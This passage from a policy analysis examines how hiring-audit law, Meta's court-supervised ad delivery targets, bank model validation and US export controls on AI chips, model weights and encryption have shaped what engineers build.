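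The city's law relied partly on employers' fear that the EEOC would act on a low ratio, but federal pressure has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that the federal government argued in a June 2026 memo that such enforcement conflicts with Title VII. Applicants can still sue on their own, so publishing a low ratio remains risky.

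Stricter enforcement would probably produce more audits, but not necessarily better tools. DLA Piper advises employers to list their tools, obtain a proper audit, check their notices and keep records of all this. None of these steps involves changing a tool with a poor ratio, and the law doesn't require employers to make such a change.

### What the law did create

The law's defenders can point to an auditing industry and a public record that hardly existed before. Employers now have to find independent auditors, and firms have begun to specialise in the work. Gerchick and colleagues used the audit reports to assemble an open dataset of results, and the reports also allowed researchers to describe the method's flaws in detail. Other governments can copy the useful parts and correct the rest. I think this is a fair defence of a first attempt, but a weaker one now that the law has applied for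 more than three years.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who have carried out these audits themselves, write in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) that the new industry has no consensus on how to perform one, and they warn that quality may vary widely. They propose borrowing from financial auditing, with published criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and a clear verdict on whether the system passes. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an auditor can only certify that a company did the calculation, not that its system is fair.

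Auditors could also test the tools directly. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at least be able to run inputs of their choice through a system and see the outputs. But the city's rule allows an audit based entirely on records of past decisions. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino add that auditors depend on the audited company for data, and suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random sample of systems.

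Gaebler and colleagues show what such a test might look like. They made eight versions of each teacher's application, changing the name, pronouns and similar details to suggest a different race or sex, and had eight language models rate them. The models rated women moderately above men, and mostly rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately above white ones. These models are several generations old, so the result matters less than the method. The method separates a model's reaction to a name from real differences between applicants, which an impact ratio can't do. But a tool that ignores names would pass even if it penalised something closely tied to sex, such as a career break.

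The law also led some employers to stop using the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes others that did the same without any enforcement. This changes how companies hire, but it isn't clearly an improvement for applicants, because the employer may replace the software with a recruiter whose decisions nobody audits.

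### Fairness work without a legal duty

Many technology companies employ people to look for unfairness in their systems even where no law requires it. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 such people in the United States, including engineers, product managers and researchers. Unlike New York's auditors, they could in principle influence a system before its release, but they had little authority over products. They relied on personal relationships and support from executives, and often had no established process for working with product teams.

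Specialists could persuade a product team by arguing that a change would satisfy a regulation or that unfairness was a defect in the product. A specialist working on a CV-screening tool might point out that it overlooks good candidates because it misreads women's career breaks, and a product manager would probably treat this as a bug. The specialist would struggle to argue that the company shouldn't use software to rank people at all. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics" because it leaves out concerns that neither the law nor product quality covers.

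The specialists had more lasting success when they built their work into things other teams already used, such as release procedures, standard documents and reusable software. Even then, the new procedures often didn't change the direction of the product. These findings rest on the specialists' own accounts, but people don't usually understate their own influence, so the finding that they had little authority is fairly credible.

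Local Law 144 gives these specialists only a weak regulatory argument to make to product managers. If the impact ratio for women is 0.67, the law only requires the customer to publish it.

The four-fifths rule seems to have had more effect on at least one vendor. Before the New York law took effect, pymetrics was already trying to remove bias from each model it built, and it treated this EEOC rule as the relevant standard. In a study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The threat of lawsuits probably explains much of the company's decision to build in a control based on a numerical threshold.

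Bommasani and colleagues found disparities in pymetrics' hiring software, perhaps because the applicants for a given job differed from the people in the data that pymetrics used to build the model. A requirement to check each position after launch and correct any disparities could have caught them. Under the city's rule, an audit that pooled positions could have reported a ratio of 0.90 for the same software.

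## What happened when regulators set numerical targets or required independent validation?

A court-supervised numerical target led Meta to change who saw housing advertisements. The same system had much less effect on job and credit advertisements, for which no court had set a number. US bank regulators instead pressed banks to give a team that had not built a model the power to limit or refuse its use. In both cases, somebody other than the developers could measure the model and had at least some access to it.

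### How an ad can discriminate when the landlord doesn't

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing, and settled at once. It was the department's first case over algorithmic discrimination under that act. One allegation concerned tools that let advertisers target housing ads by traits such as race, or at people who resembled their existing customers.

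The other allegation concerned how Meta itself chose who saw an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues describe this process in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). Each time Meta can show someone an ad, the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction. An ad's total score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will click or take some other desired action, plus a quality score.

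Suppose a landlord aims an ad at everyone in a city and bids $5 a click. If Meta's model gives Anna a 2% chance of clicking and Ben a 1% chance, the ad scores 12 cents for Anna (2% of $5, plus 2 cents for quality) and 7 cents for Ben. Against a rival ad that scores 10 cents, the landlord's ad reaches only Anna. If the model tends to predict fewer clicks from Black users, they will see fewer apartment ads, even though the landlord excluded nobody.

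Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act at the time. It stopped offering the lookalike tool for housing ads and agreed to build software, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), to correct the skew.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

The VRS compares two groups. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the people who saw this ad. Meta weights eligible users by how many ads they saw in those 30 days, so heavy users count for more. The variance is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the two audiences:

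variance = ½ · Σ |eligible share − actual share|

For example, suppose the eligible audience is 60% white, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, and the ad's impressions (the times Meta showed it) are split 70%, 8%, 14% and 8% among those groups. The differences are 10, 7, 1 and 2 points, and the variance is half their sum, or 10%.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but doesn't record their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal areas. If 30% of Americans with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white one to live in a certain area, the odds that a user with that name in that area is Black are 3 × 4 to 7, or 12 to 7, which is a probability of about 63%. Meta applies a 50% cut-off to these estimates, adds random noise to the totals and uses only those totals.

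When the variance is too high, the VRS changes the landlord's bids. In the example, multiplying the bid for Ben by 1.7 raises the ad's score to 10.5 cents, enough to beat the rival. According to Meta, the VRS uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to reduce the variance. It raises or lowers the bid based on the latest variance and a string of numbers that summarises the viewer. It doesn't receive anybody's race or sex. It then measures the variance again and repeats the process while the ad runs.

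### Agreeing on the numbers

Mashayekhi and other Meta staff (2023) note that even experts have struggled to define fairness in particular contexts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta set one definition and left the numerical targets for later. The two sides met every month while Meta built the system and reported its test results, and the settlement would have lapsed if they had not agreed on targets by the end of the year. The government therefore negotiated with evidence of what the software could do, which most regulators lack when they choose a threshold. But Meta supplied that evidence, so the targets may reflect what Meta found convenient.

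Each target is the share of housing ads whose variance must stay within 5% or 10%. The table shows the targets that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) filed with the court for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and the results for May to August 2024.

| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance within 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
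| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for the wider set of ads with at least 300 impressions. But the targets allowed up to 19% of the larger ads to exceed the 10% limit for race by any amount. An ad could also meet the limit while giving a small group far less than its share of impressions. In the earlier example, Black users got 8% of the impressions instead of 15%, and the variance was still within 10%. By the impact ratio used in New York's hiring audits, their result would be about 0.46, far below four-fifths.

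### What the outside verifier could see

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. In its first five reports, covering January 2023 to August 2024, Guidehouse verified that Meta had met the targets.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth report, describes two kinds of check. First, the firm recalculated the results from Meta's totals for each ad and matched Meta's figures exactly. This rules out arithmetic errors but not errors in the totals. Second, because it had no data on individual users, it invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads and ran them through Meta's sampling and race estimates to see whether the software worked as described.

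The second check was more demanding. Guidehouse also tested how much the weaknesses it found could affect the results. For some ads, the impression count by sex differed from the count by race by more than 20% because Meta could not classify some viewers. Guidehouse recalculated the results as if all these ads, and all ads with too small a sample of eligible users, had failed. For ads with at least 300 impressions, the share within 10% for race fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%.

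Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and got no information about costs, so it had little means of verifying Meta's totals. The agreement allowed Guidehouse to ask for more information and let a court settle any dispute over access. If Meta missed the targets, it first had to explain why and propose a fix. Two misses in a row could lead to formal dispute proceedings. Guidehouse could not stop an ad or require a change to the system.

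### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS as ordinary advertisers. They couldn't run a housing ad without it, because Meta rejects housing ads that advertisers fail to declare. So they used ads for other things, such as a hair product, golf and university courses, and ran each one twice, declaring one copy as housing to switch the VRS on. They ran 36 pairs, spent $20 on each ad, and used North Carolina voter records to build audiences balanced by race and sex.

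Without the VRS, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs where it was measured. With the VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. The researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline by averaging the ads that used the VRS, which may make those ads look closer to the baseline than they were. The raw figures still show a large change, with Black users receiving 60–65% of the impressions of the hair product ad without the VRS and 43–44% with it.

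This is some of the best evidence that a legal duty changed a machine learning system, since the same ad reached different people with the VRS on than with it off. But with the VRS on, ads also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. In four of the six pairs that used the hair product ad, both of the groups compared saw less of it, a result called levelling down. Imana and colleagues found that another method, splitting the advertiser's budget, reached more people in every group and cost less than the VRS, which gives up the cheapest impressions.

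### What the targets left out

The settlement counted impressions, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman could have zero variance for sex. Imana and colleagues instead recommend measuring how many people in each group see the ad.

The targets also weighted every ad above the minimum size equally. Imana and colleagues looked at 32,867 political ads from 2024, because Meta publishes data on those, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could have met the 10% target for race while leaving nearly four-fifths of impressions uncorrected. Nobody has shown that it did, but Guidehouse could check by comparing the sizes of the ads that passed and failed.

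*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers and enforcement agencies written with feedback from two of the same researchers, adds that the system covers only race and sex, while the Fair Housing Act also protects people by disability, religion, national origin and family status. The system can also miss skewed delivery across combinations of race and sex. If an audience has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, an ad shown only to Black men and white women has zero variance for both race and sex.

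Most of these gaps come from the choice of what to measure, so better engineering would not have closed them. Once the lawyers had agreed to measure impressions, engineers had no legal reason to care how many people an ad reached.

### Job and credit ads, and the end of oversight

Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, but the settlement's targets did not cover them. Imana and colleagues reran the hair product ad, declaring it first as a job ad and then as a credit ad. Black users received 55–60% of the impressions, nearly as many as without the VRS, and the variance stayed above 10%. The test used one ad and three audiences, so it is weak evidence about job and credit ads in general. Still, the company and the basic software were the same as for the ads the settlement covered, and the main known difference was a target that a court could enforce.

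The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced court oversight through 27 June 2026. The targets bound Meta only for the agreement's term, so afterward Meta would be free to loosen the system or switch it off, subject to the Fair Housing Act. Little information is public about the last part of the term. The department's web page on the case was last updated in January 2025 and lists no verification report after December 2024. Outsiders could check how the system performed by repeating the paired test, which would cost $1,440 in advertising for 36 pairs at $20 an ad.

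### Independent validation in banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk that a model is wrong or misused. The guidance, SR 11-7, asked banks to subject models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. It did not set an accuracy target.

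According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The earlier cases show what happens when one of these is missing. Privacy champions often lack the incentive, Google's privacy reviewers seem to have lacked the competence or the mandate, and the fairness specialists interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* lacked influence.

A validator who receives a new credit model checks whether its design makes sense, tests it on loans the developers did not use, and compares its predictions with what borrowers later did. The validator might find that the developers trained the model only on loans from years of low unemployment. The bank could then refuse the model, or allow it only for loans under $10,000 until the developers fix the problem. The guidance says that a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies until it fixes them, except under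 tight constraints. It also calls for staff with the authority to restrict a model's use.

| | Meta's housing ads | Bank models under SR 11-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Percentages filed with a court | The bank's own tests and limits |
| Access | Totals for each ad, and tests on invented users | The model, its data and its documentation |
| Who checks | An outside firm that Meta pays | Bank staff who did not build the model, with regulators examining their work |
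| If the check fails | Meta explains, and a dispute can follow repeated failures | The bank can limit or refuse the model |

Bank validators have more access and more power than Guidehouse had, but their results are much harder to see because bank examinations are confidential and there is no public count of the models that validators have blocked or changed. The guidance is not legally binding, though a bank that ignores it can expect criticism from its examiners.

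Bankers complain that validation is slow and expensive and that staff write documents to satisfy examiners. The cost is a real problem for a small bank with a few simple models. The documents are easier to defend than the cost, since a validator can't test an assumption that nobody wrote down, but a long file can also hide the fact that nobody challenged anything. Counting the models that validators restricted would help show whether they were challenging models or only adding paperwork.

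Large language models don't fit easily under SR 11-7, which defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates. That arguably leaves out a chatbot that writes text. A bank that rents a language model also usually can't inspect its training data, and the vendor may change the model without much notice. Supporters of the guidance reply that it already covered vendor products and that a bank can validate its own use of them. For a tool that summarises complaints, a validator could compare 500 summaries with the originals and count the serious omissions. This works for a narrow task but less well for a general assistant.

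### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Like an employer, a lender can lose a disparate impact case by refusing an effective, less discriminatory alternative. Many models can predict repayment almost equally well, so a careful lender trains a range of them with different variables and settings and compares the results. For most loans other than mortgages, US rules generally bar lenders from asking an applicant's race, so lenders often estimate it from surnames and addresses, as Meta does. The figures below are invented. Accuracy here means the chance that the model ranks a borrower who repays above one who defaults.

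| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | 0.780 |
| Alternative 1 | 59% | 46% | 0.78 | 0.778 |
| Alternative 2 | 56% | 48% | 0.86 | 0.745 |

If accuracy varies by 0.004 from one test sample to another, the lender has little reason to reject the first alternative. The second reduces accuracy by more than that, and the law doesn't specify how much accuracy a lender must give up, so compliance staff and the business have to settle it between them.

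When a lender searches 500 candidate models, the one with the best mix of accuracy and fairness probably ranks first partly by luck, so an independent validator should test it on fresh data before the lender relies on it. The same test protects against a developer who wants to keep the current model and compares it only with poor alternatives.

### The federal retreat

After the Meta settlement, lawyers at Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor expected the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to use the agreed variances as a guide when it examined other companies' advertising. They noted that the government had alleged both deliberate use of protected traits and disparate impact, while the remedy mostly measured disparate impact.

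Federal policy has since moved away from disparate impact. After President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate impact cases, the OCC told its examiners in July to stop looking for disparate impact in bank lending. In November the CFPB proposed a rule to exclude it from the main federal law on credit discrimination. The bureau had also closed an investigation into Meta's advertising for financial services, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Escapes CFPB Probe Into Financial Services Advertising* (2025), though that investigation may not have concerned discrimination. The OCC also loosened validation, telling community banks in October 2025 that it did not require them to validate models every year.

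Lenders still face some legal pressure over disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it, and an executive order can't overturn that. States can also act, as Massachusetts did in July 2025 when it reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that included a failure to test its lending model for disparate impact. A national lender therefore still has a reason to search for less discriminatory models, but its compliance staff can no longer tell the business that a federal bank examiner will ask to see the results.

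## How did export controls change what engineers build and who may see it?

US export controls led Nvidia to redesign its chips for China within months. They also restrict which engineers may open certain design files and which customers may rent large amounts of computing power. Few privacy or fairness laws have affected engineering so directly. But Nvidia's engineers designed the new chips to meet the written limits, and the chips were still more useful for advanced AI than the government had intended.

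### Licences and liability

The main American export rules are the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces them and keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code and a technical description. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the intended use. An ordinary laptop can go almost anywhere, but an advanced AI chip needs a licence to go to China.

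BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that a company meant to break these rules. The maximum per violation is $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also ban the company from exporting. Wilful violations are crimes, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Some duties depend on what the exporter knew, but being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so avoiding questions gives a sales team little protection.

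An American employer can sometimes defend itself against a harassment claim by pointing to its complaint procedure. For exporters, a good compliance programme can reduce the penalty but is not a defence, so they gain less from procedures that exist only for show.

### Designing chips to the limit

The first limits on AI chips, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it reached a processing score of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia kept their processing power, cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

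Connection speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But good engineers could partly make up for slower connections. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication.

In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies as the measure around which Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips. BIS wanted to cover chips that fell below the old limits but were still useful for training advanced AI with military uses, according to Export Compliance Daily. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) relies on two measures instead. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

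TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical number of multiply-and-add steps (A × B + C) the chip can do each second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, as it does on manufacturers' data sheets, so TPP is the advertised number of operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. A chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives similar results for both. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts.

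The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Dividing by area makes it harder to avoid the limit by selling many small chips that together match a large one.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. It performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*. Its TPP is 2,368 by either measure (296 × 8 or 148 × 16). The H20 uses the same silicon die as the H100, which measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the same figure.

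| The 2023 rule covers a data-centre chip with | Why the H20 escaped |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP is 2,368 |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Density is 2.9 |
| TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92 | TPP is 32 too low |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Density is 0.3 too low |

The H20 would have fallen under the controls with 1.4% more processing power. The density limit also gave Nvidia a reason to use more silicon than it needed. Wccftech reports that the H20 has 78 working blocks of cores on a die with room for 144. BIS counts the whole area of the die, apparently including the idle blocks. The same performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have pushed the density to the limit of 3.2.

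Nvidia did much the same with gaming cards, which the rule does not cover if their TPP is below 4,800. Its RTX 4090 was over that limit. The version for China, the RTX 4090 D, has about 11% fewer cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

Neither measure in the 2023 rule covers memory speed, though memory usually limits a trained model more than processing power does when it answers questions. The H20 can read its memory at 4 terabytes a second, about a fifth faster than the original H100. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) calculated that one of Nvidia's new China chips was over 20% faster than the banned H100 at this work. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours tighter controls, identifies that chip as the H20.

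When Patel and colleagues wrote, about three weeks after BIS released the rule, Nvidia already had samples. The company may have expected the change, because BIS had discussed the new limits at length with its industry advisory committees. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit, she would control it the next day. The H20 stayed outside the controls for another sixteen months.

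### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge because it had stock and supply orders for a chip with essentially one market. A company that designs a product to just meet an export limit risks being unable to sell it if the government tightens the limit.

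The government reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). Chinese regulators then banned imports of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips (IFP, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, 2025).

In January 2026 BIS went much further and agreed to consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS (2026) named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. IFP had estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. BIS had not limited memory speed in 2023, and the limit it now set was high enough for both chips to pass.

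Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the existing export limits, but in 2026 officials seem to have set new limits to suit chips that were already on the market. By AMD's figures, the MI325X has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,900, just under the new rule's limit of 21,000. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that only the MI325X and Nvidia's H200 fell under both the rule and the accompanying 25% tariff.

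The rule made licences conditional on Chinese buyers screening their own customers and an independent US laboratory testing the chips, according to a BIS (2026) press release. The tests can confirm how fast a chip is, but not how it is used. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, argues that verifying who uses the chips, and for what, is nearly impossible once they are in China.

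By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested, according to a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Responding to the report, a BIS spokesperson said the agency's licensing followed the January rule, which imposed significant extra security requirements. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, from three unnamed people, that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. If that is accurate, government licensing has the same weakness as a company's own review process, since the people in charge can hurry the reviewers.

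Few of the approved chips had arrived by July, when the head of BIS told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also required import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the third quarter and then stopped shipping, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the end of 2026, the United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China.

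### Which engineers may see a design

Under US law, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Suppose a Californian company designs radar chips whose technology needs a licence for China, and hires a Chinese engineer on a work visa. If she reads the drawings, or a colleague explains them to her, the company has exported the technology to China. Permanent US residents and refugees don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

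Companies usually manage this risk with a technology control plan. The plan lists the controlled files and equipment, names the people who may use them, and sets out safeguards such as locked rooms, separate servers, briefings and access permissions. The permissions are built into the server, so they block an unauthorized engineer even if her manager has forgotten the briefing. But they depend on someone classifying each file correctly, as with the labels in Meta's Policy Zones, and they don't prevent colleagues from discussing a design in person.

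The 2023 chip rule exempted deemed exports from its new licence requirements, so American chip companies could keep foreign engineers on these projects. Other controlled technology, like the radar chip's, has no such general exemption.

Employers can also restrict access more than export controls require. It's easier to leave a foreign engineer off a project than to apply for a licence, and the decision may leave no record. US law limits how far employers can go. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens, partly by demanding foreign passports from permanent residents who did not need a licence.

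### Screening customers, including those who rent

Exporters also have to know their customers. Staff compare a buyer's name with government lists, above all the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence for goods others can buy freely. They should also check the buyer's address, its owners and whether the order makes sense for its business, since a mismatch is a warning sign.

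Until November 2026 these checks mostly concerned the recipients of the chips. A Chinese company could often rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre, because the physical controls did not cover remote access. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

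BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. Companies also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, although the rule largely exempts American companies operating there.

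"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. A data centre that crosses the limit later also needs a licence, and data centres that were already over it have 90 days to get one.

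To stay below the limit, a cloud provider needs to know who ultimately owns each customer and how many chips its Chinese customers are using in total. Software could count the chips and refuse new work once the limit is reached, but people would have to supply the ownership records. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power for these customers from the rest. Lawyers are therefore already advising on network layout, much as earlier rules shaped the layout of the H20.

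AI labs have added limits of their own. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from China or other regions it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. A lab can enforce such a rule by refusing accounts, though a customer who hides behind a shell company may get through.

### The rule on model weights

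For a few months in 2025, export controls also covered AI models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January, controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a type of threshold that also appears in frontier AI laws. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open model. A lab would have needed a licence to send a covered model's weights abroad, unless one of several exceptions applied.

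Weights are files, and a cloud provider may automatically copy them to several countries so that users get quick answers. The lab's engineers would therefore have had to limit this copying to allowed locations. They would also have had to record the computing power used in each training run so that the lawyers knew which models the rule covered.

Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the control on weights stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS formally removed it in November 2026. Labs that had waited to build the controls saved the money that others had spent complying with a rule that was never enforced.

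Today, no entry on the control list is specific to model weights, but labs still can't send weights to barred customers or for certain military uses.

### Ciphers that outlived the law

Engineers can also leave a control in place long after the law behind it has gone. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. Software companies generally needed permission to export ciphers with keys longer than 40 bits, and a similar limit of 512 bits applied to RSA, a method used to exchange keys. Netscape therefore released a web browser with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everyone else. Engineers also built the weak "export-grade" options into SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic, so that both versions could connect to the same websites.

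A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. The same machine would need more than two years for a 56-bit key and far longer than the age of the universe for a 128-bit key.

The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many servers kept supporting the old export-grade encryption. In March 2015 researchers revealed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could change the browser's request to ask for export-grade encryption. A server that still supported it sent back a 512-bit key, and a bug made many browsers accept this key, which they had not asked for. The attacker could break the key in about seven hours, for around $100 of rented computing power, and then read the traffic. About a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted still supported the weak keys.

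Two months later, researchers described Logjam, a similar attack on another method of exchanging keys. It affected 8.4% of the million most popular websites. Most of the vulnerable servers shared one 512-bit prime number, so after a week of calculations for that number, an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute.

The weak ciphers also left the Americans whom the export rules were meant to protect vulnerable, because their browsers visited the same servers. Engineers had added these ciphers to comply with the law. After 2000, no law required them to remove the ciphers, and doing so risked cutting off customers with old browsers. A company that builds a legal limit into its software therefore needs somebody to track the law and remove the limit when it expires.

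The control list still uses the old key-length thresholds. The 2023 rule text describes encryption with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits or RSA keys longer than 512 bits, although most of the controls don't apply to mass-market products.

### Where compliance programmes failed

BIS's published guidelines recommend eight elements for an export compliance programme: management commitment, risk assessment, export authorisation, record-keeping, training, audits, handling violations, and a written manual. In two large cases, companies had people doing much of this and still failed.

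In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than 7.4 million hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei was on the Entity List, and in 2020 BIS had extended the controls to some products made abroad with certain American technology or equipment. According to BIS, Seagate had wrongly considered only the last stage of manufacturing instead of the whole process. Its two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate continued for about a year and became Huawei's sole supplier of hard drives.

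Seagate maintained that it had believed the sales were legal. That belief might have helped under a privacy law that weighs reasonable efforts, but the company was liable under export controls anyway. It had misinterpreted the rule, so every later check would have approved the drives by the same mistaken test. When its competitors withdrew, someone independent of the sales team should have reread the rule. The penalty was more than twice BIS's estimate of the profit from the sales.

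Cadence, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015 because of its work on supercomputers. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary disguised the sales by using another name for the university. One sales manager told colleagues to use its real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive".

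Cadence had export compliance staff, but employees hid the customer's identity from them. A check that compares names against a list fails when the sales team supplies a false name. Checking who was using the equipment and where would have given the compliance staff evidence that did not depend on the salespeople.

Both companies failed on the parts of the law that required judgment or investigation, rather than on a number that an engineer can calculate from a data sheet, such as the H20's 2,368.

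### Why engineers paid attention, and what it cost

Clear limits, heavy penalties and liability without intent all helped export law change what engineers built. Nvidia's lawyers could give its chip designers a numerical limit, which lawyers can't do in most privacy cases. The large Chinese market for the H20 also gave Nvidia a commercial reason to redesign instead of leaving China. A New York employer whose hiring tool gets a poor impact ratio has no comparable reward for fixing it, because the city's law sets no passing score.

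The same clarity let Nvidia work out how much performance it could keep. BIS responded by changing the measure, and Nvidia adapted again. According to *The H20 Problem*, the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the 2023 rule stopped it. Regulators could update the limits faster, but frequent changes make it harder for companies to plan, and sudden ones can be expensive, as the H20 charge shows. Longer notice would help companies plan, but BIS argued in 2023 that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

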